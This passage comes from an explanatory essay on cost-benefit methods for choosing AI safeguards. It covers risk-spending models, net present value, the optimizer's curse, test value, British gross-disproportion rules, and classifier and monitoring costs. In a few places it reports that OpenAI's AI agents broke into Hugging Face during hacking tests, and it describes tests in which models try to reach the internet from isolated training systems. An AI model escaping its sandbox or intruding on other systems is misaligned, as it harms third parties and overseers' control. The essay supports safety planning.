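In his main case, the risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one-half, and society has ten years to act. He finds that it should spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the inputs, drawing φ from between 0 and 1 and ξ from between 0 and 0.99. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those where the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

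These percentages appear too high in the March 2025 draft. Jones puts yearly consumption at $56,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $88,000, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10m a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending against ten years of output but the value of life against one year of consumption.

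With both in the same units, the first dollar of spending in the main case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year. The case for large spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than the draft suggests. (Jones doesn't claim to know exactly what the right number is, as Gilson (2026) reports.)

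Jones's simulations also treat uncertainty differently from the two-level simulation described earlier. In each one, he calculates the best spending for known values of φ and ξ, then averages the answers. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing those values, so it should test each possible amount across all the simulations and pick the one with the best average result. The company faces the same problem with B, which is worth buying in three-quarters of the draws from the staff's range for its effectiveness. Averaging the best choices would give three-quarters of B, which the company can't buy.

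Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. Including them would raise the recommended spending. The size of the increase would depend on how much weight they receive, which is again a value judgement.

He also notes that AI developers' actions hugely affect other people, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. In the worked example, a subsidy of just over $1.75m a year would make B worth buying for the company with $500m to lose. If a severe event would cost society $20bn, B would save society $50m a year.

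## Counting costs and choosing a set of safeguards

In the worked example, safeguards A, B and C cost $0.5m, $3m and $8m a year. Real safeguards are harder to price because much of their cost is never invoiced. Besides purchase, installation and running costs, Stogner and Voicu tell analysts to count staff training, the cost of eventually removing the safeguard, and "induced costs" such as slower systems and time spent on false alarms. For an AI company, the induced costs can exceed all the others.

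### Computing, refusals and staff

Some of the most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic trained these AI filters on examples it generated from written rules about what its model Claude may help with. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

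Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs much less computing. Anthropic first tried a filter that reads each answer together with the question. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing than the first version. Anthropic then added an initial check that needs little computing because it uses internal activity the model already produces as it writes. Only exchanges that this check flags as suspicious go to the larger filter.

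| Design | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Larger filter on every exchange | about 36% | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, then the larger filter | about 1% | 0.05% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the successor, reports its overhead as 3.5% of the first version's computing. The first version's overhead was 23.7% of the model's computing, so the successor's is about 0.8%. Reading the 3.5% as a share of the model's computing would overstate the overhead about fourfold. The refusal rates may not be comparable either, because the first comes from a sample of conversations, the later ones count single queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

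Suppose the company in the worked example spends $200m a year on running its model. A filter like the first version would cost $47m a year in computing, and one like the successor would cost $2m. Either would be worth buying to prevent the full $180m of yearly harm. But a company that can lose only $500m would itself save just $45m of that. Its return would be −5% on the first version and more than 2,000% on the second, although the risk and the filter's effectiveness are the same.

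Refusals are harder to price. If the company receives a billion harmless requests a year, it would refuse 3.8 million of them at a 0.38% refusal rate and 500,000 at a 0.05% rate. If each refusal loses $1 of business, which is a guess, the annual cost would be $3.8m or $0.5m. The average rate also doesn't show which customers are refused most. Biologists and security researchers ask far more questions that look dangerous than other customers do, and they may be the ones who leave.

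A safeguard can weaken a product without refusing anything. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands some requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch, though the model later answered it normally. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* describes an immunologist who triggered it with standard cancer terminology. It also reports that Anthropic had said the switch would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an upper limit and includes sessions the filter correctly flagged, so it isn't a false alarm rate. A company could measure the cost directly by turning the safeguard on for a random half of its customers and comparing how much each half spends.

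Monitoring an AI agent's actions can take more computing than filtering a chat. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning, and staff have to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm can therefore stop useful work. The 20% and Anthropic's 1% are for different jobs, so they don't show which company is more efficient.

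Staff costs can be small by comparison. Anthropic's successor went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. At $200 an hour, another invented price, that comes to $340,000.

### Costs paid in time

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

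Nobody outside OpenAI can put a price on its training pause. Its executives gave no estimate of the delay, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Two weeks of revenue would be the wrong figure, because the company kept selling its existing models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to safety work, so those resources weren't idle.

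A better estimate is the extra profit that the delayed model would have earned. Suppose the company in the worked example expects a new model to add $52m a year to its profit until a rival overtakes it on a fixed date. A two-week delay then costs $2m. The delay costs nothing if something else was already holding up the release, and much more than $2m if customers permanently switch to a rival during the delay.

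If installing B caused that delay, B would cost $5m in its first year, the same as it saves, so its first-year return would be 0%. In later years it would cost only $3m, so the company needs a way to combine the figures for different years.

### Net present value

A dollar saved in three years is worth less than a dollar today, because the company could invest today's dollar in the meantime. Net present value adds up a project's costs and savings after reducing later amounts to allow for this:

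**net present value = −cost at the start + sum over each year t of (saving − running cost) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could expect from other uses of the money. At 15%, B's net saving of $2m a year is worth $4.6m over three years. Subtracting the $2m cost of the delay leaves $2.6m, so B is still worth buying, provided it keeps its effect.

Stogner and Voicu apply the method to three firms that are considering the same email filter against ransomware. It costs each of them $1m over three years:

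| | Bank | Consulting firm | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $700,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Paid each year | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss prevented each year | $567,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Return over three years | 70% | 20% | 140% |
| Net present value at 15% | $366,000 | −$15,000 | $970,000 |

The consulting firm's return is positive, but its net present value is slightly negative because it pays most of the cost up front and receives the savings later. If it spread its payments as the manufacturer does, the net present value would rise to about $57,000.

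Stogner and Voicu also give the bank a first-year return of 21%, but they count the bank's whole expected loss of $850,000 as a saving. The filter prevents only $567,000 of that loss, so the first-year return on the initial $700,000 is −19%.

Stogner and Voicu suggest raising the discount rate for safeguards whose benefits are uncertain, so that a company prefers a definite gain to an expected reduction in losses of the same size. This is doubtful for a safeguard against ruin, because a higher discount rate makes the company pay less for it, and Venter and Underwood showed why a company may sensibly pay more than the expected saving. If the simulation already draws effectiveness from a range, raising the discount rate also counts the uncertainty twice, which Stogner and Voicu warn against.

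### The Gordon-Loeb model and its 37% rule

Net present value can show whether one purchase is worthwhile. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb asked how much a company should spend on protection in total. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v and would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability to s(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise:

**expected net benefit = (v − s(z, v)) × L − z**

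They assume that s falls smoothly as spending rises, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings the risk to zero. The company should stop spending when the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Their best-known result is that the best z never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A simple case shows where that number comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same proportion k of whatever loss remains, so that spending z leaves vL × e^(−kz). The next dollar prevents one dollar of loss when k × vL × e^(−kz) = 1, and rearranging gives:

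**best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(y) ÷ y, where y = k × vL**

The right-hand side is largest when y equals e, where it is 1/e. For the $20m of severe losses that the worked company expects each year, the best spending would be:

| Share of the remaining loss that each $1m removes | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5m | 2% |
| 12.7% | $7.4m | 37% |
| 50% | $3.8m | 19% |
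| 90% | $1.7m | 8% |

The company should buy little protection if it is weak, because it isn't worth the money, or if it is very strong, because a little is enough. The 37% applies only at one point in between.

The rule has exceptions, although Stogner and Voicu write that it holds "no matter the assumptions". *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, explains that Gordon and Loeb demonstrated the rule for two broad classes of s. Mathematicians later extended it to many more. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs some exceptions. One meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and can justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition about smoothness, Willemson found cases that justify spending nearly 100%. In those cases, each dollar is almost as useful as the one before until the danger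 is gone, so it makes sense to keep spending.

The rule can also fail when a company has to buy a safeguard whole. C costs $8m, more than 37% of the $20m expected loss. If C failed independently of the existing filter, it would save $18m, and a company that followed the rule would turn down a net benefit of $10m a year. The bank's email filter has a positive net present value, but it also costs slightly more than 37% of the expected loss over three years. Stogner and Voicu treat the rule as a prompt to look for a cheaper option, which seems reasonable.

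The limit also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. If a severe event would cost society $20bn, the expected loss is $200m a year and the limit, at 37% of that, is $74m.

### Return per dollar or total benefit

Ranking safeguards by return on control can give a different order from ranking them by net benefit, which is the saving minus the cost. Safeguard A returns 200% and safeguard B returns 67%, but B's net benefit is $2m a year and A's is $1m. A company with enough money should buy both.

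When money is short, buying the safeguard with the highest return first can lower the total net benefit. A manager with $3m who does this will buy A and have $2.5m left, which isn't enough for B. Spending the whole $3m on B would have doubled the net benefit.

To compare them directly, the manager can calculate the return on the extra money. Choosing B instead of A costs $2.5m more and saves $3.5m more, a return of 40%. B is the better choice unless the company could earn more than 40% on that $2.5m elsewhere. Ranking by return works well when each safeguard costs only a small part of the budget, because little of the budget is left unspent.

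### Why savings don't add up

Suppose half of C's failures come from a cause it shares with the existing filter (a beta factor of 0.5). C alone then costs $8m and saves $9.5m, and B alone costs $3m and saves $5m. Both look worth buying, and adding the savings gives $14.5m.

But C leaves only $10.5m of severe losses, and B prevents a quarter of that, or $2.6m, which is less than its $3m cost. Together they save $12.1m. If the company already has B, adding C saves only $7.1m more and costs $8m. So each is worth buying only if the company doesn't have the other.

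| Set | Cost | Saving | Net benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5m | $1.5m | $1.0m | 200% |
| B | $3m | $5m | $2.0m | 67% |
| C | $8m | $9.5m | $1.5m | 19% |
| A and B | $3.5m | $6.5m | $3.0m | 86% |
| A and C | $8.5m | $11.0m | $2.5m | 29% |
| B and C | $11m | $12.1m | $1.1m | 10% |
| A, B and C | $11.5m | $13.6m | $2.1m | 18% |

A's saving does add to the others because A prevents ordinary incidents and doesn't affect severe ones. The best set is A and B. All three together still have a positive return, so a company that checked only the full set would approve it and pay $8m a year for the third safeguard, which adds $7.1m to the savings.

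Some safeguards are worth more together, such as an alarm system and a team that responds to its alarms. If each costs $1m and they save $3m together but nothing separately, a company that considers them one at a time will reject both.

An analyst therefore has to simulate each set of safeguards as a whole. The program can generate the severe attempts once, record which safeguards would stop each attempt, taking account of any shared causes of failure, and reuse those results for every set. An attempt gets through a set only if every safeguard in it fails. Ten candidate safeguards make 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can check quickly. Thirty make about a billion, so the analyst may have to start with a good set and try swapping safeguards in and out, with no guarantee of finding the best set.

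### Choosing under a budget

Choosing the most valuable set of safeguards that fits a budget is a knapsack problem. The best set depends on whether the company can keep what it doesn't spend. With a budget of $8.5m, A and B give the highest net benefit and leave $5m unspent. A department that will lose any unspent money has a reason to buy A and C instead, since they prevent more loss. A company that cares most about its worst years can use the same search to minimise CVaR instead of expected loss.

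In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015), Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues compared three ways for a small business to choose a set of safeguards. The business had twelve kinds of software weakness and could choose from seven types of safeguard, each available at several levels. They assumed that an attacker could strike anywhere, so they judged each set by the expected damage at the weakest point.

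The first method was a knapsack calculation. The second was a game in which the defender picks a package of safeguards and the attacker picks a target. The third was a hybrid that used a small game to decide how widely to apply each safeguard, then a knapsack calculation to choose among the results.

When safeguards had no indirect costs, such as slower systems or annoyed staff, the full game did at least as well as the other methods. With ordinary indirect costs, the full game was generally best for small budgets, but the hybrid gave better protection for large ones. The hybrid's advantage grew as indirect costs rose. This seems to be a reason to use the hybrid for AI safeguards, which can have large indirect costs.

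The comparison seems to favour the hybrid, however, because Fielder and colleagues scored the methods on damage alone. The other two methods included indirect costs in the final choice of package and sometimes gave up protection to avoid them, while the hybrid had dealt with those costs at an earlier step. Adding indirect costs to the damage score might have narrowed the gap.

A plan also has to be simple enough to follow. At one budget level, the full game produced a mixture of four packages, with some safeguards covering only 41% or 77% of the system. The knapsack method always gave one level for each safeguard. Fielder and colleagues worry that staff may carry out a complicated plan badly and leave the system less safe than a simpler plan would.

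All of these methods need estimates of how well each safeguard works. Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested what happens when those estimates are uncertain. They used ten safeguards and thirteen weaknesses, and added up to 25% uncertainty. For a budget of 10 units, the best choices were:

| Uncertainty | Safeguards chosen |
|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 1, 3 and 9 |
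| 15% to 20% | 1, 3 and 7 |
| 25% | 1, 3 and 10 |

The choice of the third safeguard changed, but average expected damage moved by no more than 2 points on a scale of 100, and by no more than 1 point at budgets of 15 units or more. A few safeguards produced most of the reduction in damage, and several others were about equally good additions. Raising the budget from 10 to 25 units had a larger effect, reducing average damage from 26–29 points to 13–14.

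This suggests that a company needn't spend long choosing between two sets with similar results. But the study varied each safeguard's effectiveness around a value that was right on average, and Fielder and colleagues note that errors in opposite directions tend to offset one another. If a new kind of attack defeats every filter at once, the errors are all in the same direction, and the set that looked best could be much worse than one with more varied safeguards.

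### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are right on average, they can mislead a company that picks the option with the highest one, because that estimate often happens to be too high. Smith and Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten vendors offer monitors that each cost $3m a year and would actually save $3m a year, a return of 0%. The company tests all ten, and its estimate of each monitor's savings has a standard error of $2m. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will on average be too high by 1.54 standard errors, or $3.1m. The monitor with that estimate will therefore appear, on average, to save $6.1m a year, a return of about 103%.

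| Equally good options | Average overestimate for the winner | With a standard error of $2m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | $1.1m |
| 5 | 1.16 | $2.3m |
| 10 | 1.54 | $3.1m |
| 100 | 2.51 | $5.0m |

Comparing more options therefore makes the winner's estimate less trustworthy. The effect is smaller when one option really is much better than the rest, because it would usually win without luck. It is also smaller when the estimates share an error, such as an overestimate of the number of attacks, because a shared error doesn't help one monitor beat another.

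The usual correction is Bayesian. Before looking at the test results, the company decides what savings it would expect from monitors of this type. Let m be the average it expects, t the standard deviation of true savings around m, and s the standard error of the test. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is:

**corrected saving = m + w × (estimated saving − m), where w = t² ÷ (t² + s²)**

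With m at $3m, t at $1m and s at $2m, the weight w is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The winner's estimate shrinks from $6.1m to $3.6m, and its return falls from about 103% to about 20%.

When every test is equally precise, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged and affects only whether the winner is worth buying. When precision varies, it can change the ranking:

| | Estimated saving | Standard error | Weight | Corrected saving |
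|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | $6m | $2m | 0.2 | $3.6m |
| Monitor Y | $5m | $0.5m | 0.8 | $4.6m |

A new safeguard that did extremely well in a small test can rank below an older one that did well in a large test.

Choosing m and t is difficult because few AI safeguards have a record to base them on. If m is too low, the company will reject good safeguards. It can get some help from the tests themselves. If the ten estimates have a variance of 5 (in squared millions of dollars) and test error accounts for 4 of that, the true savings have a variance of about 1, so t is about $1m, though this figure is rough with only ten monitors. The correction can't remove an error that all the tests share.

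The company can also test the winner again with new attacks and use only the second result. Luck in the first round can't inflate that result, because the company didn't use it to choose the winner.

### What a test is worth

The company can calculate the most it should pay for a second test. Suppose C is equally likely to save $18m a year, because it fails independently of the existing filter, or to save nothing, because the two always fail together.

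Without a test, C saves $9m on average and costs $8m, so buying it has an expected net benefit of $1m. With a perfect test, the company would buy C only if it works. It would then gain $10m half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $5m. The test is worth the difference, $4m. In general:

**value of a perfect test = average of the best net benefit in each case − best average net benefit without the test**

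An imperfect test is worth less:

| Chance that the test gives the right answer | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | $4m |
| 90% | $3.1m |
| 80% | $2.2m |
| 60% | $0.4m |
| 55% | $0 |

The 55% test is worthless because the company would buy C whatever the result. Even after a bad result, C would have a 45% chance of saving $18m. That is an average saving of $8.1m, which just covers the cost.

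The time a test takes can also reduce its value. If a perfect test takes three months and the company goes without C until it has the result, the test adds $2.75m in the first year instead of $4m, before subtracting the cost of the test itself. Here, though, a good test could be quick, because trying C on 30 attempts that got past the existing filter, as suggested earlier, would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

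Testing C is still worth up to $4m when B is also available. Without a test, the company's best choice is B alone, with a net benefit of $2m. With a test, it would buy C alone if C works, gaining $10m, and B alone if C doesn't, gaining $2m. That averages $6m, which is $4m more than without the test. The company would therefore also use the result to decide whether to buy B.

Testing B itself is worth far less. Given the staff's range of 5% to 45% for its effectiveness, a perfect test would raise the average net benefit only from $2m to $2.25m. The gain is small because B has only a one-in-four chance of being a bad purchase, and the company could lose at most $2m a year on it. Stogner and Voicu recommend this kind of calculation so that analysts don't waste effort on inputs that won't affect the choice. Here, the company could justify paying up to sixteen times as much for a test of C as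 for a test of B.

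## Checking the result and deciding when to require a safeguard anyway

The manager who approves a safeguard is seldom the analyst who simulated it. Five checks can help the manager decide whether to trust a finished ranking:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the ranking survive plausible changes in effectiveness and dependence? | The best choice changes within the ranges that staff believe |
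| Does the safeguard exceed its break-even effectiveness? | A safeguard that only just broke even could easily have passed the same test |
| Which harms does the simulation omit? | A sensible safeguard returns exactly −100% |
| Does monitoring get credit for what it reveals? | A safeguard that detects problems without stopping them saves nothing |
| Could the safeguard cause harm? | The run with the safeguard contains no new kind of loss |

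### Changing effectiveness and dependence

In the worked example, the company believes that B, the monitor, prevents between 5% and 45% of the severe events that get past the existing filter. It doesn't know the beta factor b, the share of failures that C, the second filter, has in common with the first. The purchase with the highest net benefit against severe events depends on both:

| B prevents | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
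|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | C | C | Neither |
| 25% | C | B | B |
| 45% | C | B | B |

Safeguard A is worth buying in all nine cases because it acts on ordinary incidents. The choice between B and C fails the check, so the manager should ask for a test of C on attempts that got past the existing filter before approving either.

Analysts often vary one input at a time, which can miss a problem that appears only when two inputs change together. If the filter stops 93% of severe events instead of 90%, B saves $3.5m and still covers its $3m cost. If B prevents 20% of the remaining events instead of 25%, it saves $4m and also covers its cost. But if both are true, B saves only $2.8m, less than it costs.

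Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wants this kind of analysis particularly from companies that use cost-benefit figures to argue against a further safeguard. That emphasis seems right, because those companies have the most reason to choose inputs that favor their case.

Knowing which input matters most also helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran a Monte Carlo simulation of a change to its licensing rules and found an average net benefit of $86m, with a 90% range of $69m to $102m. Even the bottom of that range is well above zero, so the decision holds across it. The largest source of variation in the savings was the time that reactor operators would need for environmental analyses.

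### Break-even effectiveness

A manager may not need to know exactly how well a safeguard works, only whether it works well enough to repay its cost:

**break-even effectiveness = yearly cost ÷ expected yearly loss that the safeguard acts on**

| Safeguard | Cost | Loss it acts on | Break-even | Assumed effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5m | $2m | 25% | 75% |
| B | $3m | $20m | 15% | 25% |
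| C, with b at 0.5 | $8m | $20m | 40% | 47.5% |

Safeguard A could be a third as effective as the company assumes and still break even. B and C have much less room for error, so they need better evidence.

Suppose B stops 8 out of 30 attempts that got past the filter, or 27%. That is above the break-even rate of 15%, but a monitor that stopped only 15% on average would do at least this well about 7% of the time. If B stops 25 out of 100, that chance falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume independent attempts. A fresh test matters even more if the company chose B because it scored best among several monitors, since the top score is probably inflated by luck (the optimizer's curse).

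The break-even point doubles from 15% to 30% if the existing filter turns out to stop 95% of severe events. If B's effect halves every six months, B has to start at about 28% to average 15% over the year.

### Harms missing from the simulation

The example company's simulation includes ordinary incidents and attacks on hospitals, but not the possibility that the company's own AI agents break into another firm during a test of their hacking ability, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Stronger isolation of the computers used for such tests would therefore show a return of −100%, however well it worked.

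Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find such missing events. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Their procedure moves events from the last group into the second:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
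2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

The model for this is an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The programme described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium. It also gave the wind direction and the neighbourhoods that the dust would reach. Insurers then had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, even though no such attack had ever happened. The exercise mainly concerned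 the size of the loss, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability.

They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. They also recommend stories in which a different earlier action would have prevented the catastrophe. Such a story shows the analyst where a safeguard could act.

In the worked example, the scenario might be that the company's agents break into a medical supplier during a hacking test. If underwriters gave this a 2% yearly chance and a cost of $300m, adding it to the simulation would raise the expected loss by $6m a year. Isolation that costs $1m a year and prevents half of these events would then save $3m a year, raising its return from −100% to 200%. It would be worth buying as long as the expected loss missing from the simulation was more than $2m a year.

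When a story is detailed, the analyst should ask for the probability of the whole category of events it represents, and enter that probability once. A bomb at one corner at one hour is far less likely than a similar bomb somewhere in the country, so entering the probability of the exact story would understate the risk. But if the underwriters priced the whole category after each of ten similar stories, adding the results would count the same risk ten times.

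Carpenter and colleagues support the method with a mathematical model rather than a trial, and the model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario after recording it. They accept that the method can't remove all uncertainty. A company may want to skip the fifth step for some stories, since a detailed account of an attack could help an attacker.

### What monitoring reveals, and what safeguards can break

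Monitoring can be valuable even when it stops nothing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, which revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests and monitoring that follows a whole run. A simulation that counted only the harm prevented during that period would miss most of the benefit.

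Suppose B's findings let the company in the worked example improve its filter from 90% to 91%. The filter then leaves $18m of severe loss instead of $20m, and B removes a quarter of the remaining $18m. The better filter saves $2m a year and B saves $4.5m, so B's return rises from 67% to 117%, before subtracting the cost of improving the filter. The analyst should credit B only with findings that the company wouldn't have made anyway and will act on.

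Better monitoring can also look harmful when a company compares its incident records from before and after. A company that used to notice half of its incidents and now notices nine-tenths will record 80% more of them, even if the true number hasn't changed.

Some safeguards cause harm. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects operators to consider new risks from a safety measure, such as the measure activating when it shouldn't. If hospitals rely on the example company's AI system, an unnecessary emergency shutdown could cause harm. Safeguard B could also create a risk by storing whole conversations. If this added a 1% yearly chance of a $100m theft, B's return would fall from 67% to 33%. At 2%, B would break even.

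Testing a safeguard can be risky too. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its isolated training systems. These tests may reveal a gap before a training run does, but a model that finds one may reach the internet. OpenAI's guidelines make such tests "subject to a safety analysis", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

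### The British test of gross disproportion

A sound analysis can show that a safeguard would cost more than it saves. Regulators in some industries may require it anyway.

British law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court decided that a practicable measure is unreasonable only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of an HSE draft, expresses this as a ratio. An employer can leave out a safeguard if:

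**cost ÷ benefit > F**

F is the disproportion factor. The cost has to be more than F times the benefit, so the employer must buy any safeguard whose return on control is at least 1/F − 1. HSE has no fixed formula for F, but it lists some rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station:

| F | Where it applies | Lowest return that still requires a purchase | Break-even for B | Break-even for C |
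|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | Low risks to the public | −50% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 3 | Risks to workers (the upper end) | −67% | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | High risks to the public | −90% | 1.5% | 4% |

In the earlier example with two possible worlds, C cost $8m and saved $3.4m, so it cost about 2.4 times what it saved. The company could refuse to buy it if the factor were 2, but not if it were 3.

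Two details of the British method further favour safeguards. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts any savings to the employer, such as cheaper equipment replacement, from the safeguard's cost before comparing it with the benefit. HSE also uses an effective discount rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. At that rate, preventing $1m of harm 20 years from now is worth about $740,000 today, compared with $61,000 at the 15% used earlier for the email filters.

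A cost-benefit analysis can support a decision about a safeguard, but HSE doesn't accept it as the only argument. ONR's inspectors ask what more an operator could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do so. They usually expect protection at least equal to established good practice, meaning practice good enough to meet the law rather than the best available. ONR doesn't consider whether the operator can afford a measure. AI has little established practice to start from, and ONR accepts that good practice is less helpful in novel cases.

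The test has critics. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law's wording. In *ALARA in Action*, Devanney argues that British regulators required a change to a reactor's vents whose cost vastly outweighed its benefit, since it would have avoided only a radiation dose comparable to that from eating a banana. This is one critic's account, but it shows how regulators can end up ignoring cost even when applying a rule meant to allow for it.

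### How US reactor operators compare safeguards

When a US operator applies to renew a reactor's licence, it analyses "severe accident mitigation alternatives", which are changes that could make a severe accident less likely or less harmful. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, publishes a template for this analysis. The operator puts a monetary value on radiation doses, property damage and other consequences, estimates how much of this expected loss each change would prevent, and subtracts the cost of the change.

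An invented plant shows how this works. Suppose that it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident each year and that an accident would cost $20bn. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year, or about $4.2m over 20 years at a 7% discount rate. That is the most that any change could save, so the operator can immediately reject anything more expensive:

| Change | Cost | Loss prevented | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
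|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | $1m | 30% | $1.3m | 0.8 |
| Filter on the vents | $6m | 50% | $2.1m | 2.8 |

The pump is worth buying, but the vent filter costs more than the total expected loss from the risk. A British regulator that multiplied a safeguard's benefit by 3 or 10 before comparing it with the cost could still require the filter.

Analysis of a real design can show that nothing more is worth adding. EDF Energy reports that AREVA's analysis of the EPR, a reactor design submitted for US certification, found no further changes justified by cost and benefit. EDF Energy likens this American process to the numerical part of the British one. The result is unsurprising because a design that already has to meet strict safety requirements has little expected loss left to remove.

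The maximum-benefit screen would also work for an AI company. The company in the worked example can reject any safeguard against severe events that costs more than $20m a year, unless its estimate of severe losses is too low. NEI's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019) gives operators a procedure for judging whether new information changes an earlier analysis. An AI company would need to make that judgment for each new model.

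### How AI developers decide that safeguards are sufficient

AI developers have mostly tied their requirements to what a model can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a model with a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they also set conditions for halting development when protections were insufficient.

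The level of harm a framework covers makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $2bn hospital attack in the worked example would fall far below the financial threshold, though it might reach the threshold for deaths and injuries. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

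The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it define tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with Californian law, but the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation.

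SaferAI's main objection is that a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a safeguard removes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), it argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and can't replace its output, which is the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, so both pass the same threshold and install the same filter, which stops 90% of severe events. If one company has ten attackers a year and the other has a hundred, the filter leaves $20m of expected loss at the first and $200m at the second.

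The objection seems right, but thresholds have a practical advantage. A developer can measure a model's capabilities before release, while the number of attackers is largely a guess. The EU code is partly in line with SaferAI's position, since it also calls on developers to model serious risks.

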